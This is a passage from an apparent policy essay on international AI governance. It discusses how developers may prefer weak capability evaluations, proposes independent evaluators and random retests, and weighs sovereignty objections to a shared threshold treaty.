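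Commitments may also encourage weak testing. If a high score delays a release, the developer has a reason to prefer evaluators who don't try very hard, and an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to go along. Putting the burden of proof on the developer solves only part of this problem, because it discourages short tests but not weak ones. Suppose a model can break into 30% of networks with good prompts but only 5% with careless ones. The chance of 14 failures in a row is under 1% with good prompts and 49% with careless ones.

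A minimum tuning budget in the protocol would help, as would a rule that someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay auditors. A second institute could also use its own prompts to retest a random sample of the models that passed. If it retested one in five, a developer that relied on gentle tests for five models would face a 67% chance of at least one retest. These measures would still miss dangerous capabilities that both institutes fail to elicit properly, so B still needs a safety margin.

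A company can avoid obligations even more easily if its policy has no thresholds. Under the frameworks of April 2026, OpenAI had obligations under its cyber threshold that Anthropic didn't have. If thresholds remain voluntary, the companies that write the clearest ones will bear the heaviest burden. This is a reason for governments to set a common minimum.

The political objection to a treaty is loss of sovereignty. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States would give up more than most countries, because a foreign body could delay products that matter to its economy and armed forces. China might object just as strongly to inspectors in its data centres. Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and the unwritten agreement in Shenzhen gives little reason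 to doubt him.

Countries can share a rule without giving an international body power over their decisions. Countries A and B could each write the same threshold, deadline and rule for uncertain results into their own laws. If A's institute found that a model exceeded the threshold, B's regulator would have to make a decision within ten working days, but nobody in A could tell it what to decide. Each country could also withdraw after giving notice.

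A country like B already lacks full sovereignty under the present arrangement. Its hospitals use models that a foreign company tested under a policy the company can rewrite, and a foreign government can cut off the institute whose results B relies on. B would give up some freedom if it promised to act on a shared threshold, but it could ask A for timely, usable results in return. The United States already has the developers and the access, so other governments would have to offer it something else in return, such as not repeating an American institute's tests.
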